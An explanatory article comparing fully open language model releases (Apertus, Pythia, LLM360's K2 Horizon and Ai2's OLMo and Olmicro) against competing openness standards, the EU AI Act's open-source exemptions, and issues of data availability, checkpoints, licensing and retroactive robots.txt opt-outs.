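# Apertus and other fully open language models: OLMo, Pythia and LLM360

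## What "fully open" means

Apertus is a family of large language models, programs that learn from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They released the first models in September 2025 with a technical report, *Apertus* (2025), and followed with Apertus 1.5 in 2026. Many developers let the public download a model, but the Swiss group also published the training data or the means to rebuild it, the code, and copies of the model saved during training. Researchers call the few models released this way "fully open".

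Three older projects are also fully open. EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, released Pythia in 2023 as a set of models for studying how models change during training. Researchers at the company Petuum, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and several American universities started LLM360 the same year, and it has produced the models Amber, CrystalCoder and K2. OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle.

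"Fully open" has no standard definition, and sources disagree about what developers must release about the training data. *Instella* (2025), the report on another fully open model, counts a release as fully open if it includes a recipe for the data. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) uses "fully open source AI" only for systems released with the complete training data. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) requires all of the data "or a large percentage" of it.

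### The parts of a release

A language model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. They are enough to run the model and to adapt it. In pretraining, the longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. This produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions.

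Training data means the text used at all of these stages. If a corpus is too large or legally difficult to release, a developer may instead publish a data recipe, which lists the sources, filters, mixing proportions and scripts others need to rebuild it. Code covers the programs that prepare the data and train, run and test the model. An intermediate checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training, ideally with the optimizer state, the running averages that the training algorithm needs to resume from that point. Logs record the training run, including how the prediction error fell and where it suddenly jumped. Evaluations are test results, with the questions and code used to produce them. A license sets out what other people may do with each part. Developers often forget to include one. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of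 Hugging Face Hub, a large site for sharing models, in which 65% of models and 72% of datasets had no license.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the developer withholds some or all of the training data or code. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists the minimum such a release must include: complete weights, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. With these, a user can run the model on private hardware, read the probability it gives to every possible next token, inspect its internal numbers, and fine-tune it (train it further on new examples).

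The same user cannot rebuild the model from scratch, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, and cannot look up what it was trained on. If test questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect memorization rather than skill, and *Instella* lists such contamination among the things that are hard to audit when data is withheld. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) add in *LLM360* that anyone who trains an open-weight model further risks repeating documents from its original training data, and repeated text harms a model disproportionately. Partial disclosure may not be enough to reproduce a model. Meta disclosed the data mixture of its first LLaMA model but withheld the code that processed it, and models trained on an open reconstruction of that mixture did not fully reproduce LLaMA's test scores.

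### Four standards and who keeps them

The Model Openness Framework, which White and colleagues wrote at the Linux Foundation and partner institutions, distinguishes completeness from openness. Completeness is how many parts of the work a developer releases, and openness is whether the license on each part lets others use, study, change and pass it on freely. The framework lists 17 components and sorts releases into three classes, each including everything in the class below it.

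| Class | What the developer must release |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card (short standard descriptions of the model and its data) |
| II, Open Tooling | All of Class III, plus training code, inference code (for running the model), evaluation code and evaluation data |
| I, Open Science | All of Class II, plus a research paper, the training datasets, the code that preprocessed them, and intermediate checkpoints |

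A release that omits one required component drops to a lower class. Each component except datasets also needs a suitable open license. White and colleagues accept datasets under any license or none, because most pretraining text is under copyright. If a dataset is too large to supply in processed form, they accept links to the raw datasets together with the preprocessing code.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the definition of open source software, took its list of components from this framework but turned it into a yes-or-no test. Under its Open Source AI Definition 1.0 (2024), users must be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must supply data information, code and parameters. Code means the complete source code for processing the data, training the system and running it. Parameters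 means the weights, and the definition mentions intermediate checkpoints only as something this "might include".

The new requirement is data information, which must be detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe all the training data, including where it came from and how it was selected, labeled and filtered. The developer must also say where to get any data that is publicly available or that third parties supply, free or for a fee, but doesn't have to release the data itself with the model. OSI applies the same requirements to anyone who advertises "open source weights", so an ordinary open-weight model doesn't qualify, no matter how permissive its license is.

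LLM360's definition comes from model builders, who apply it mainly to their own releases. In 2023, Liu and colleagues committed to publishing all training code and settings, the exact pretraining data, the logs, and every checkpoint saved during training, with optimizer states where they apply. *LLM360 K2* (2025) added a record of training incidents and the team's responses. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) currently words the standard as "the full development history", with checkpoints from every training stage, pretraining data, training logs, and all training, evaluation and infrastructure code. The only data on that list is the pretraining data. For the later stages, the team released pipelines that others can use to regenerate the data, so even the standard that is strictest about history accepts pipelines in place of part of the corpus.

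In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) of Radboud University in Nijmegen split openness into 14 dimensions instead of setting a single threshold. The European Open Source AI Index grades each model on all 14. Five concern availability: data for the base model, data for the model that users talk to, the weights of each, and the training code. Six concern documentation: descriptions of the code and the hardware, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a model card and a datasheet. The last three concern access: a packaged release, an unrestricted API, and OSI-approved licenses for the whole project, including data sources. No dimension specifically covers checkpoints or logs.

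The Index's graders are lenient about data. According to Blankvoort's guide to the Index, *Assessing data transparency* (2026), disclosing any one of the list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method or the full dataset counts as satisfactory. Blankvoort advises people with a particular use in mind to check for themselves.

Grading also allows a model with a restrictive license to rank high if it is open in other respects. The research collective BigScience released its multilingual model BLOOM with its data and code, but under terms that forbid certain uses. White and colleagues therefore call it "source-available" rather than open. Yet in the European Open Source AI Index's listing of August 2026, BLOOMZ, which is built on BLOOM, ranks near the top alongside OLMo.

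### The dispute over OSI's data rule

While the Open Source Initiative (OSI) was drafting its definition, volunteers tested it on existing models. OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* says that Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. OSI stresses that these results "are not certifications of any kind", and it does not review individual systems. The tests predate Apertus by about a year.

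The three older projects all passed, so the dispute is mostly about other models that could pass, those whose developers describe their data carefully but share none of it.

Critics focus mostly on the freedom to study. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) argues that studying a model involves understanding its training data and procedures, so a promise of free study means little without them. The paper overstates its case where it treats the definition as a rule about weights, since OSI does require the full training code, but it is right about data. The Index's makers also argue in an article that open source generative AI must include full access to the sources of its training data. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, instead objected to the test's format, telling ITPro that OSI should have described a spectrum rather than set a "one size fits all"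 test.

OSI replies that training data is not a model's source code. Programmers change Linux by editing its source, but a trained model can be changed without going back to the original data. The volunteers who analyzed existing systems rated the training and data-processing code as more important than the data for modifying a model. The law also limits data sharing. Medical records and much Indigenous knowledge cannot circulate freely, and an article on All Things Open, a site about open source, notes that the European Union's exceptions for text and data mining permit training on copyrighted material but not redistributing it. OSI argues that requiring the full data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche of models trained on open data, while proprietary developers went on using everything else.

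This reply is convincing about modification and the law but weaker about study. The Open Source Initiative grants that training data is important for studying these systems. It also says that developers find training hard to replicate reliably even on their own systems, which makes "substantially equivalent" hard to verify from a description. In its FAQ, it says that data anyone may legally reshare "must be shared", but its definition requires only a list of public data and where to find it. A developer who lists such data without sharing it could therefore meet the definition but not the requirement in the FAQ.

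EleutherAI, which had already published Pythia's data, endorsed the definition anyway. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* quotes its director, Stella Biderman, calling the definition "a necessary step". The definition may still change. OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (November 2026) reports on the first of a series of meetings about its future. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) proposes that European funders treat OSI's definition as a minimum and use the Model Openness Framework, among other standards, to reward developers who go further. That seems sensible, since the Framework ranks releases that exceed the minimum.

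### What European law counts as open source

None of these four standards is law, but the European Union's AI Act is. It gives lighter duties to makers of free and open-source models, and it requires much less openness than OSI does. The relevant rules cover general-purpose AI models, which include most language models trained with more than 10^23 arithmetic operations.

Article 53(2) of the Act, in the consolidated text of July 2026, sets the conditions. The license must allow access, use, modification and distribution, and the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and how to use it. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a license does not qualify if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a further license above some number of users. A model is also disqualified if the provider charges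 for access or offers it only on its own site with advertisements. Providers may charge for optional support.

The Commission's conditions do not require the release of training data, training code or checkpoints, so an open-weight model under a permissive license can qualify. The Commission is also less strict than OSI about licenses. It allows proportionate, safety-oriented limits on dangerous uses, while OSI requires that licenses permit use for any purpose.

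A provider who qualifies does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or prepare documentation for companies that build on the model. It also does not have to appoint an EU representative if it is based outside the EU, for example in Switzerland. Its two main remaining duties are to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the opt-outs of rights holders, and to publish a summary of the training content. The Commission's reason for keeping these duties is that an open license does not necessarily reveal much about the data or about copyright compliance. None of the exemptions apply to a model with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider of such a model must also test it adversarially, manage its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft.

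These rules applied in late 2026. Amendments to the Act entered into force on 27 July, but they neither suspend nor postpone the duties for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

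### Three hard cases

One hypothetical developer publishes a list of web addresses and the scripts to process them, but two years later many of the pages are gone. A second trains on pages that anyone may read but nobody may lawfully republish. A third releases every training document and all the code, but only the final weights. A literal reading of the standards gives the following verdicts on these cases.

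| Standard | Source pages have vanished | Public data that may not be redistributed | All data, no intermediate checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Openness Framework | Class I at release, arguably Class II later | Class I if links and preprocessing code can stand in for copies | Class II |
| Open Source AI Definition | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| LLM360 | Fail | Doubtful | Fail |
| European Open Source AI Index | Data still counts as disclosed | Data counts as disclosed, but the license grade suffers | No effect |
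| AI Act exemption | No effect | No effect, though the copyright policy is still due | No effect |

OSI acknowledges that public data can degrade as links die, and gives this as a reason for requiring a detailed description. The model still passes because its description survives, even though no skilled person could now recover the same text. White and colleagues accepted links as a substitute for the datasets, so dead links should no longer count, although their framework has no explicit rule for releases that decay. Liu and colleagues gave credit for reconstruction scripts when they compared other models in 2023, but scripts that no longer work can hardly satisfy a demand for the exact data.

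Data that may not be redistributed is a problem mainly under LLM360's definition. The scripts might again suffice by the 2023 comparison, but the current wording specifies the pretraining data itself. Under the Index, a model with such data would pass the data criterion by listing its sources but fail the license criterion, which covers all data sources. White and colleagues suggest links for datasets that are too large to share directly but do not discuss using them to avoid a copyright problem, so the model would qualify for Class I only on a generous reading.

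The standards differ most clearly on missing checkpoints, though these are arguably a lesser loss than missing data. A group with the data, the code and enough computing power could retrain the model and save its own checkpoints, although this would be expensive and might not match the original run exactly. Computing power cannot recover training data from web pages that have since been deleted. OSI accepts both omissions, while LLM360 penalizes both without distinguishing between them.

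## What Pythia, LLM360 and OLMo release

Pythia, LLM360 and OLMo are all fully open, but their developers built them for different uses. EleutherAI wanted models that researchers could compare under controlled conditions. LLM360's founders wanted a complete record of how a model is made, and Ai2 wants outsiders to be able to pick up training partway through and change it.

### Pythia, a controlled experiment

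Researchers studying how language models learn need to compare small models with large ones, and a model early in training with the same model later. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) surveyed the model families then available and found none that allowed both comparisons. Some models in Meta's OPT family, for instance, had only two public checkpoints, and some in the BLOOM family had eight.

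Pythia is a set of 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, its own collection of English-language datasets, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. Within each set of eight, every model was trained on the same text in the same order, in batches of about 2.1 million tokens.

The fixed order matters because a model's behavior depends on what text it was trained on and when. Suppose the largest model can reproduce a certain passage and the smallest can't. If the two had been trained on different text, or on the passage at different points, the data might explain the gap. Since both were trained on the same data in the same order, they differ only in size and the few settings that have to change with size, such as the learning rate (how far each batch moves the weights). The fixed order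 also means that a checkpoint from step 5,000 was trained on exactly the first 5,000 batches, and EleutherAI supplies a script that shows what was in each batch.

Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints. EleutherAI saved one before training began, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps until the model had trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Biderman and colleagues put consistency across the Pythia models ahead of performance. They used the same batch size for all the models, although it was four to eight times the usual size for those under a billion parameters, and kept a layer design they expected to weaken the smaller models. Neither choice visibly hurt performance, and Pythia scored about as well as OPT and BLOOM models of similar size.

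The deduplicated Pile has 207 billion tokens, and the Pythia models trained on it went through it about one and a half times. Researchers can compare checkpoints from just before and just after the second pass starts to see the effect of repetition. The standard Pile, at 334 billion tokens, is longer than the training run, so the models trained on it never saw about a tenth of it. Finding a document in the Pile therefore doesn't prove that Pythia was trained on it, and Biderman and colleagues urge researchers to check with the supplied data tools.

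EleutherAI released the Pythia models and checkpoints under Apache 2.0, a permissive license that allows commercial use. In early 2023 anyone could also download the Pile, the corpus Pythia was trained on, but one of its components, Books3, contained nearly 200,000 books from a pirate site. That summer the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, sent copyright notices that got copies of the Pile taken offline. Other people then posted versions without the disputed material. In 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released a successor, the Common Pile, built from public-domain and openly licensed text. The Common Pile is legally safer for training new models, but researchers who want to know exactly what Pythia was trained on still need the original Pile, including the books.

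Pythia is also dated. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (2026), Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, and can read only 2,048 tokens at once, which is a few pages of text. Researchers can't use Pythia to study how models learn skills that its own models lack. Pythia includes only base models, trained almost entirely on English, so it shows nothing about post-training and little about how models learn other languages. Biderman and colleagues left out multilingual data because they didn't feel qualified to vet it.

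### LLM360, from Amber to K2 Horizon

Liu and colleagues released the first LLM360 models in December 2023. Amber is a general-purpose English model and CrystalCoder was trained for programming. Each has 7 billion parameters. Along with the weights, they published the code, checkpoints and data that their definition calls for, with the data in the order used in training.

In *Crystal* (2024), the later paper on CrystalCoder, the LLM360 team explained its openness by saying that training is so expensive that a few well-funded groups do most of it and keep what they learn to themselves. The team chose well-known public datasets and the design of Meta's LLaMA so that its records would be relevant to what other developers were building. Unlike the Pythia models, Amber has no smaller or larger versions to compare it with, but its records document an ordinary training run of the kind that companies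 usually keep private.

LLM360 then released a larger model, K2, also called K2 Diamond, with 65 billion parameters. *LLM360 K2* describes it as the first fully open model of that size. A second version, K2-V2, followed in 2025. By then the work had moved to the Institute of Foundation Models, part of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The institute launched K2 Horizon in September 2026.

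K2 Horizon is a family of six models. Four have 0.9, 3.7, 7 and 32 billion parameters and are dense, meaning every token passes through the whole network. The other two have 36 and 375 billion parameters and are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. The largest uses 23 billion parameters per token.

Four of the six models (3.7B, 7B, 32B and 36B) were trained on the same corpus of about 22 trillion tokens. The largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in two phases and the smallest on about 5 trillion, according to *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-focused models built on K2 Horizon. Roughly 10 trillion tokens of K2 Horizon's pretraining data are synthetic, meaning that other models generated or rewrote them.

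K2 Horizon's shared corpus makes it closer to Pythia's kind of experiment than LLM360's earlier models were, though with looser control. *K2-Horizon* reports that the four models include two pairs trained on identical batches. In each Pythia set, all eight sizes trained on identical batches. The four K2 Horizon models also cover roughly a tenfold range of sizes, compared with more than a hundredfold for Pythia. However, they can do far more than Pythia's models, and they let researchers compare a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model trained on the same text.

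K2 Horizon also covers stages of training that Pythia never had. After pretraining, the largest model went through mid-training on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, which raised the amount it can read at once to 512,000 tokens. The institute then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, to train five specialist copies for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. It merged the copies into one model and trained that further on examples. The institute published checkpoints from every stage, so a researcher who finds an odd behavior in the finished model can look for the stage where it appeared.

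### When K2 Horizon's data became public

The institute launched K2 Horizon on 3 September 2026, and press reports accepted that it was open. A Reuters story in The Express Tribune was headlined *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). Combs (2026) described the release similarly in The National, in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*.

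A day later the German site KIberblick, in *K2 Horizon: sechs Modelle unter Apache 2.0* (2026), checked what people could download. The weights of all six models were available under Apache 2.0, as promised, but the training data was not. The model cards linked to one dataset for pretraining and another for mid-training, but both links returned an access-denied error, and neither dataset appeared in the institute's public list. On the 7B model's card, the institute described the checkpoints, data and code as already public, but on the 375B model's card it wrote that they "will be released".

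So at launch K2 Horizon's largest model was an open-weight model, with more releases promised. The institute had largely kept that promise by November, when it published its paper with an inventory of links to 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, logs from 58 training runs and 17 code repositories. The pretraining data therefore became public between 4 September and the paper's publication. The inventory is the institute's own account, but readers can easily check it because it links to each item.

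The inventory still lacks the data for mid-training and post-training. The institute offers only pipelines for these stages, although the September model cards had linked to a mid-training dataset. Much of this data is synthetic, and a pipeline that generates text with a language model will rarely produce the same text twice, so outsiders can make similar data but probably not an exact copy. The inventory also doesn't list optimizer states, which researchers need to resume training exactly and which Liu and colleagues released with LLM360's first models.

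Size is also a practical obstacle. The final weights of the largest model take up 758 gigabytes. If its 68 checkpoints are each about that large, the full set takes up about 50 terabytes, more than twice the size of the training data. All 36 checkpoints of the smallest model would fit on a laptop.

The models and most of the datasets are under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, and the web corpus, TxT360-v2, is under CC BY 4.0, which requires only attribution. Other developers quickly took up the models. *Jais 3*, for example, trained the finished K2 Horizon models further on Arabic, which raised their average scores on Arabic tests by 9 to 35 points. This required only the final weights, so an open-weight release would have been enough.

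### OLMo and the "model flow"

Ai2 released the first OLMo in early 2024 and has since changed the spelling to Olmo. The second generation had models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) argues that final weights are only the last product of a long process and aren't enough for many kinds of research. It names Pythia and Amber among the projects that had already released more than final weights.

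In November 2025, Ai2's *Olmo 3* introduced the term "model flow" for "every stage, checkpoint, dataset, and dependency required to create and modify" a model. Ai2 argues that many worthwhile changes belong in the middle of training, and that people who receive only the finished model can make them only at the end. A group that wants a model to know chemistry well, for example, could take the checkpoint from before mid-training and add chemistry papers to the mid-training data.

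Olmo 3 comes in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 pretrained the smaller model on 5.9 trillion tokens and the larger on 5.5 trillion, according to the technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025). The text comes from Dolma 3, Ai2's corpus of web pages, scientific papers, code and other sources. Mid-training and a stage of training on longer documents complete the base model, which is then developed into three versions. Instruct answers directly, Think writes out its reasoning first, and RL Zero is trained by reinforcement learning without the usual fine-tuning on example answers. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) includes a chart of the development stages, where readers can click any stage to download its materials. The model weights are under the Apache 2.0 license.

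Ai2 used one of these points of entry itself. Right after the launch, it resumed the reinforcement learning run behind the larger Think model for another 21 days on 224 processors, and released the result as Olmo 3.1 on 12 December.

A better test is whether anyone else can repeat the training. In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) retrained the 7B model from scratch at Google, through pretraining and mid-training, using Google's software and chips instead of those Ai2 had used. Their model matched the original in prediction error during training and on held-out tests. The paper lists Ai2's team as co-authors, so the replication was not fully independent, and it covered only the smaller model and the first two stages. It is still strong evidence that the release is complete enough to rebuild the model from. The Open Source Initiative had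 defended its looser data rule partly on the ground that training is hard to replicate reliably, but a second team did so here on different hardware, with the data, code, settings and logs to work from.

### Olmicro, a successor to Pythia

Olmo 3's two sizes are too few for studying how behavior changes with scale, and both are expensive to retrain. Ai2 released Olmicro on 30 November 2026 to fill that gap, explicitly presenting it as Pythia's approach applied to a newer generation. Olmicro has five base models, with 275 million, 450 million, 810 million, 1.4 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. All can process 64,000 tokens at once, about thirty times as many as Pythia.

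Ai2 trained the five models in the same three stages and published 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. It saved one every 1,000 steps, except in the final stage of the four smaller models, when it saved one every 5,000. The release also includes the training data, code, evaluation results, logs and a set of shorter experiments with alternative designs. Developers seldom publish such experiments, although Ai2 estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes into exploration rather than the final model.

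The models take little enough compute for a university group to retrain them. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on a single machine with eight current Nvidia processors, and the largest takes about a week on 16 such machines. A trend line that Ai2 fitted to the test scores of the four smaller models predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points.

Olmicro is, however, less suited than Pythia to studying the effect of model size alone. Pythia's models all trained on about 300 billion tokens, while Olmicro's pretraining ran from 423 billion tokens for the smallest model to 5.07 trillion for the largest. If the largest Olmicro model can do something that the smallest can't, the reason may be its size or that it trained on twelve times as much text. Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing checkpoints that have trained on equal amounts, but those checkpoints will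 be at different points in their training schedules. Ai2's choice makes sense for models that people will also want to use, since a larger model benefits from more text.

Olmicro is also unusual in that only a fifth of its layers use full attention, the mechanism that gives standard language models direct access to all the preceding text. The rest are recurrent layers, which keep a running summary of the text. The design comes from Olmo Hybrid, a 7B model that Ai2 (2026) released in March. Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU with 49% fewer training tokens. The design saves memory on long texts, but findings about how Olmicro works internally may not carry over to models that use attention in every layer.

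### Whether Ai2 still trains large models

Olmicro's largest model is less than a tenth the size of Olmo 3's largest. It came out after a year in which Ai2 lost much of the team that had built its larger models. In June 2026, people were openly asking whether Ai2 would train another large model from scratch.

Ali Farhadi, Ai2's chief executive, left in March, and GeekWire soon reported in *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* that he was joining Microsoft along with Hanna Hajishirzi, who had co-led OLMo. By May at least ten former Ai2 staff had moved there, including what GeekWire called the core of the OLMo effort. Bill Hilf, the chair of Ai2's board, said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Money was part of the problem. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire that Ai2's 2026 programs were fully funded, but that its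 main backer, a foundation set up under the will of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, would fund individual proposals in future and was likely to prefer applied work to building open models. The foundation replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same".

Ai2 has since answered most of the question. In May it switched on a new computing cluster, paid for from a $152 million project funded by the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia. Iz Beltagy, an original OLMo team member who had returned to lead the team, listed "scaled pretraining" among its plans. On 1 October Ai2 released new training software for mixture-of-experts models. Wiggers (2026), in *Introducing Olmo-core 3*, described the software as able to scale into the trillion-parameter range and as one of the core systems behind the next Olmo. On 9 October Ai2 wrote that the next Olmo was "now in pre-training" as a mixture-of-experts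 model with the hybrid design.

Ai2 still trains models from scratch, and in October it was working on a new main model. It has not disclosed the model's size, which can't be inferred from the range its training software supports because developers often build such tools to handle more than they currently need. The largest model Ai2 has finished is still the 32B Olmo 3 from 2025. Funding from the National Science Foundation and Nvidia lasts five years, so a sudden stop is unlikely even if the foundation's priorities change.

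Post-training may be the weaker point. Nathan Lambert, who worked on it for OLMo, writes in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that he never got another large post-training project started after Olmo 3. He thinks fully open post-training recipes are about as far behind the rest of the field as they have ever been.

### The three projects side by side

| | Pythia | LLM360 (K2 Horizon) | OLMo (Olmo 3 and Olmicro) |
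|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Controlled comparison across sizes and over training | Full record of a model's development | Models that others can change at any stage |
| Models | 16, from 70M to 12B | 6, from 0.9B to 375B | Olmo 3: 7B and 32B; Olmicro: 5, from 275M to 2.7B |
| Pretraining tokens per model | About 300 billion | 5 to 22 trillion | Olmo 3: 5.5 to 5.9 trillion; Olmicro: 0.4 to 5.1 trillion |
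| Training data | The Pile; hosts removed copies after copyright notices | Pretraining data public; pipelines only for later stages | Public |
| Checkpoints | 154 per model | 380 in total | Olmo 3: from every stage; Olmicro: 1,707 in total |
| License | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0; CC BY 4.0 for the web corpus | Apache 2.0 for Olmo 3's weights |

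## How Apertus measures up

Apertus came out about two years after Pythia and LLM360's first models. The three Swiss institutions that built it, working together as the Swiss AI Initiative, wanted to publish as much as the older projects had, but also to keep text from websites that had refused AI crawlers out of the training data.

### What the two releases contain

*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two Apertus models trained from scratch, each released as a base model and as an assistant. For *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) started from the same weights and trained the smaller model on another 4 trillion tokens and the larger on another 2 trillion. They had planned 4 trillion for the larger model too, but cut the run short to free machines for the next Apertus.

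| Part | Apertus (September 2025) | Apertus 1.5 (July to October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes | 8B and 70B | 8B and 70B |
| Input | Text, up to 65,536 tokens | Text, images and audio, up to 262,144 tokens |
| Pretraining tokens | 15 trillion | 19 trillion (8B) and 17 trillion (70B), including the first 15 |
| Pretraining data | Public datasets, with scripts to filter and mix them | Public datasets with a list of versions and licenses, plus scripts |
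| Post-training data | Public | Instruction and preference data public; configuration for the reinforcement learning data |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Public, no total stated | "Major" checkpoints, plus the main post-training stages |
| Code | Data preparation, training, evaluation | Data preparation, training, evaluation |
| License | Apache 2.0 and a usage policy | Apache 2.0 and a usage policy |

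The 2025 pretraining text contains the often-quoted 1,811 languages. About 40% of the text is not in English, but the group kept the smaller languages in roughly the proportions found on the web, so most of them make up very little of it. Post-training covered 149 languages. The Swiss AI Initiative's model card, *Apertus-70B-2509*, lists all 1,811 as "natively supported", but a count of languages in the pretraining text can't establish that.

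The group published a data recipe for the pretraining corpus. Its scripts filter datasets hosted by others and combine them in the proportions used at each stage of training. The datasets include FineWeb and FineWeb-2 (large collections of filtered web pages), StarCoder for code and LLM360's MegaMath for mathematics. This is more reliable than a list of web addresses because the datasets contain the text itself, so a rebuild doesn't depend on the original pages staying online. However, the hosts may take the datasets down, as happened with the Pile.

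Swisscom (2025), the Initiative's partner telecommunications company, promised "full reproducibility of the training process" at the launch. An accident during work on version 1.5 partly tested that promise, when the supercomputer's automatic clean-up deleted parts of the processed corpus from temporary storage. Xu and colleagues report that they could regenerate every dataset from its preparation script. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the retraining of Olmo 3 at Google, because the Swiss team was running its own scripts on its own machines.

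### What was missing when Apertus 1.5 came out

Like K2 Horizon, Apertus 1.5 was less open at launch than its label suggested. In July 2026 its model card, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, listed the technical report, training pipelines and intermediate checkpoints as due in "the coming weeks". The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which EU law requires, described the new text-preparation scripts as "soon to come".

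By October the group had delivered most of this. Xu and colleagues list separate repositories for the base model and for the results of instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and preference training. They say major checkpoints from earlier in training are on branches of the main repositories. Neither they nor the 2025 model card gives the total number of checkpoints, so it can't be compared with Pythia's 154 per model or Olmicro's 1,707.

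The image and audio data come mostly from public datasets made by others. The group published an inventory with the exact version, license, download script and processing steps for each, and released four image and data collections of its own. Some of the image datasets are only lists of web addresses, so the group had to download the pictures from the original sites. Anyone who repeats the download later will find some pictures gone, so this part of the corpus, unlike the text, will become less complete over time.

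The reasoning data used in instruction tuning is public. For reinforcement learning, the group released the configuration of the data mixture. About half of the mixture's 349,300 prompts came from in-house sets that do not appear in the report's main list of released datasets.

### A usage policy on top of Apache 2.0

To download Apertus 1.5, users must accept the Apache 2.0 license and an Acceptable Use Policy, and share their email address and username. Xu and colleagues explain that this step records consent to the policy and lets the group send updates to people who deploy the model. The 2025 models also had a policy, under which the Swiss National AI Institute, a partnership of ETH Zurich and EPFL, required users to indemnify the two universities against third-party claims arising from their use of the model.

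This complicates the description of Apertus as Apache-licensed. If the policy is binding, users have obligations beyond those in the license; otherwise, the gate is mostly a request to follow the policy. Someone who receives a copy from another user under Apache 2.0 may never have agreed to the policy. Whether the models meet the stricter definitions depends on whether the policy is binding.

### Honoring refusals after the fact

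Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers what they may not collect. Developers who respect these files usually check them only at the time of the crawl. If a newspaper first blocked AI crawlers in 2024, its articles from 2016 would still be in older collections of web text, and a developer who downloaded one of those collections would get them.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied websites' AI-crawler opt-outs retroactively to Apertus's training data. They ranked web domains by how much text each contributed to FineWeb and FineWeb-2, and took the top million for English and the top million for other languages. They then checked each site's January 2025 robots.txt file for rules aimed at AI crawlers. If a site blocked those crawlers, they deleted its text from every crawl between 2013 and 2024. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual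 ones.

Few developers go this far, but the filter has gaps. The group removed text only where it found a refusal, so it kept text from any site whose robots.txt file it couldn't retrieve and from smaller sites that it never checked. A refusal also covers only the site that makes it, so if someone has copied a novel onto another website, the author's own robots.txt doesn't exclude the copy.

The robots.txt list is also out of date. Xu and colleagues write that if a page owner opts out "this year", they exclude earlier crawls of the same page. But according to the EU summary, version 1.5 used the same list as the first release, although its data runs to April 2026. A site that first opted out in mid-2025 would therefore not be on the list.

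Opt-outs are even harder to respect for images. For MINT-1T, a very large collection of web pages with pictures, the filter removed about 2% of the data. Keeping only the domains covered by the group's robots.txt records would have removed about 96%, so nearly all of this dataset comes from sites whose opt-outs the group had not checked. Other image datasets keep only the address of the server that stores the picture, which may be unrelated to the picture's owner, and the group recorded that it could not filter those datasets by domain. The model card accordingly says that Apertus 1.5 respects opt-outs "where possible".

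### Whether refusals get in the way of reproduction

Researchers can honor websites' refusals and still reproduce a model exactly, as long as everyone uses the same list. The Swiss group published its lists of blocked domains along with the robots.txt files it collected. A researcher who applies the January 2025 lists to the same versions of the source datasets should get the same text.

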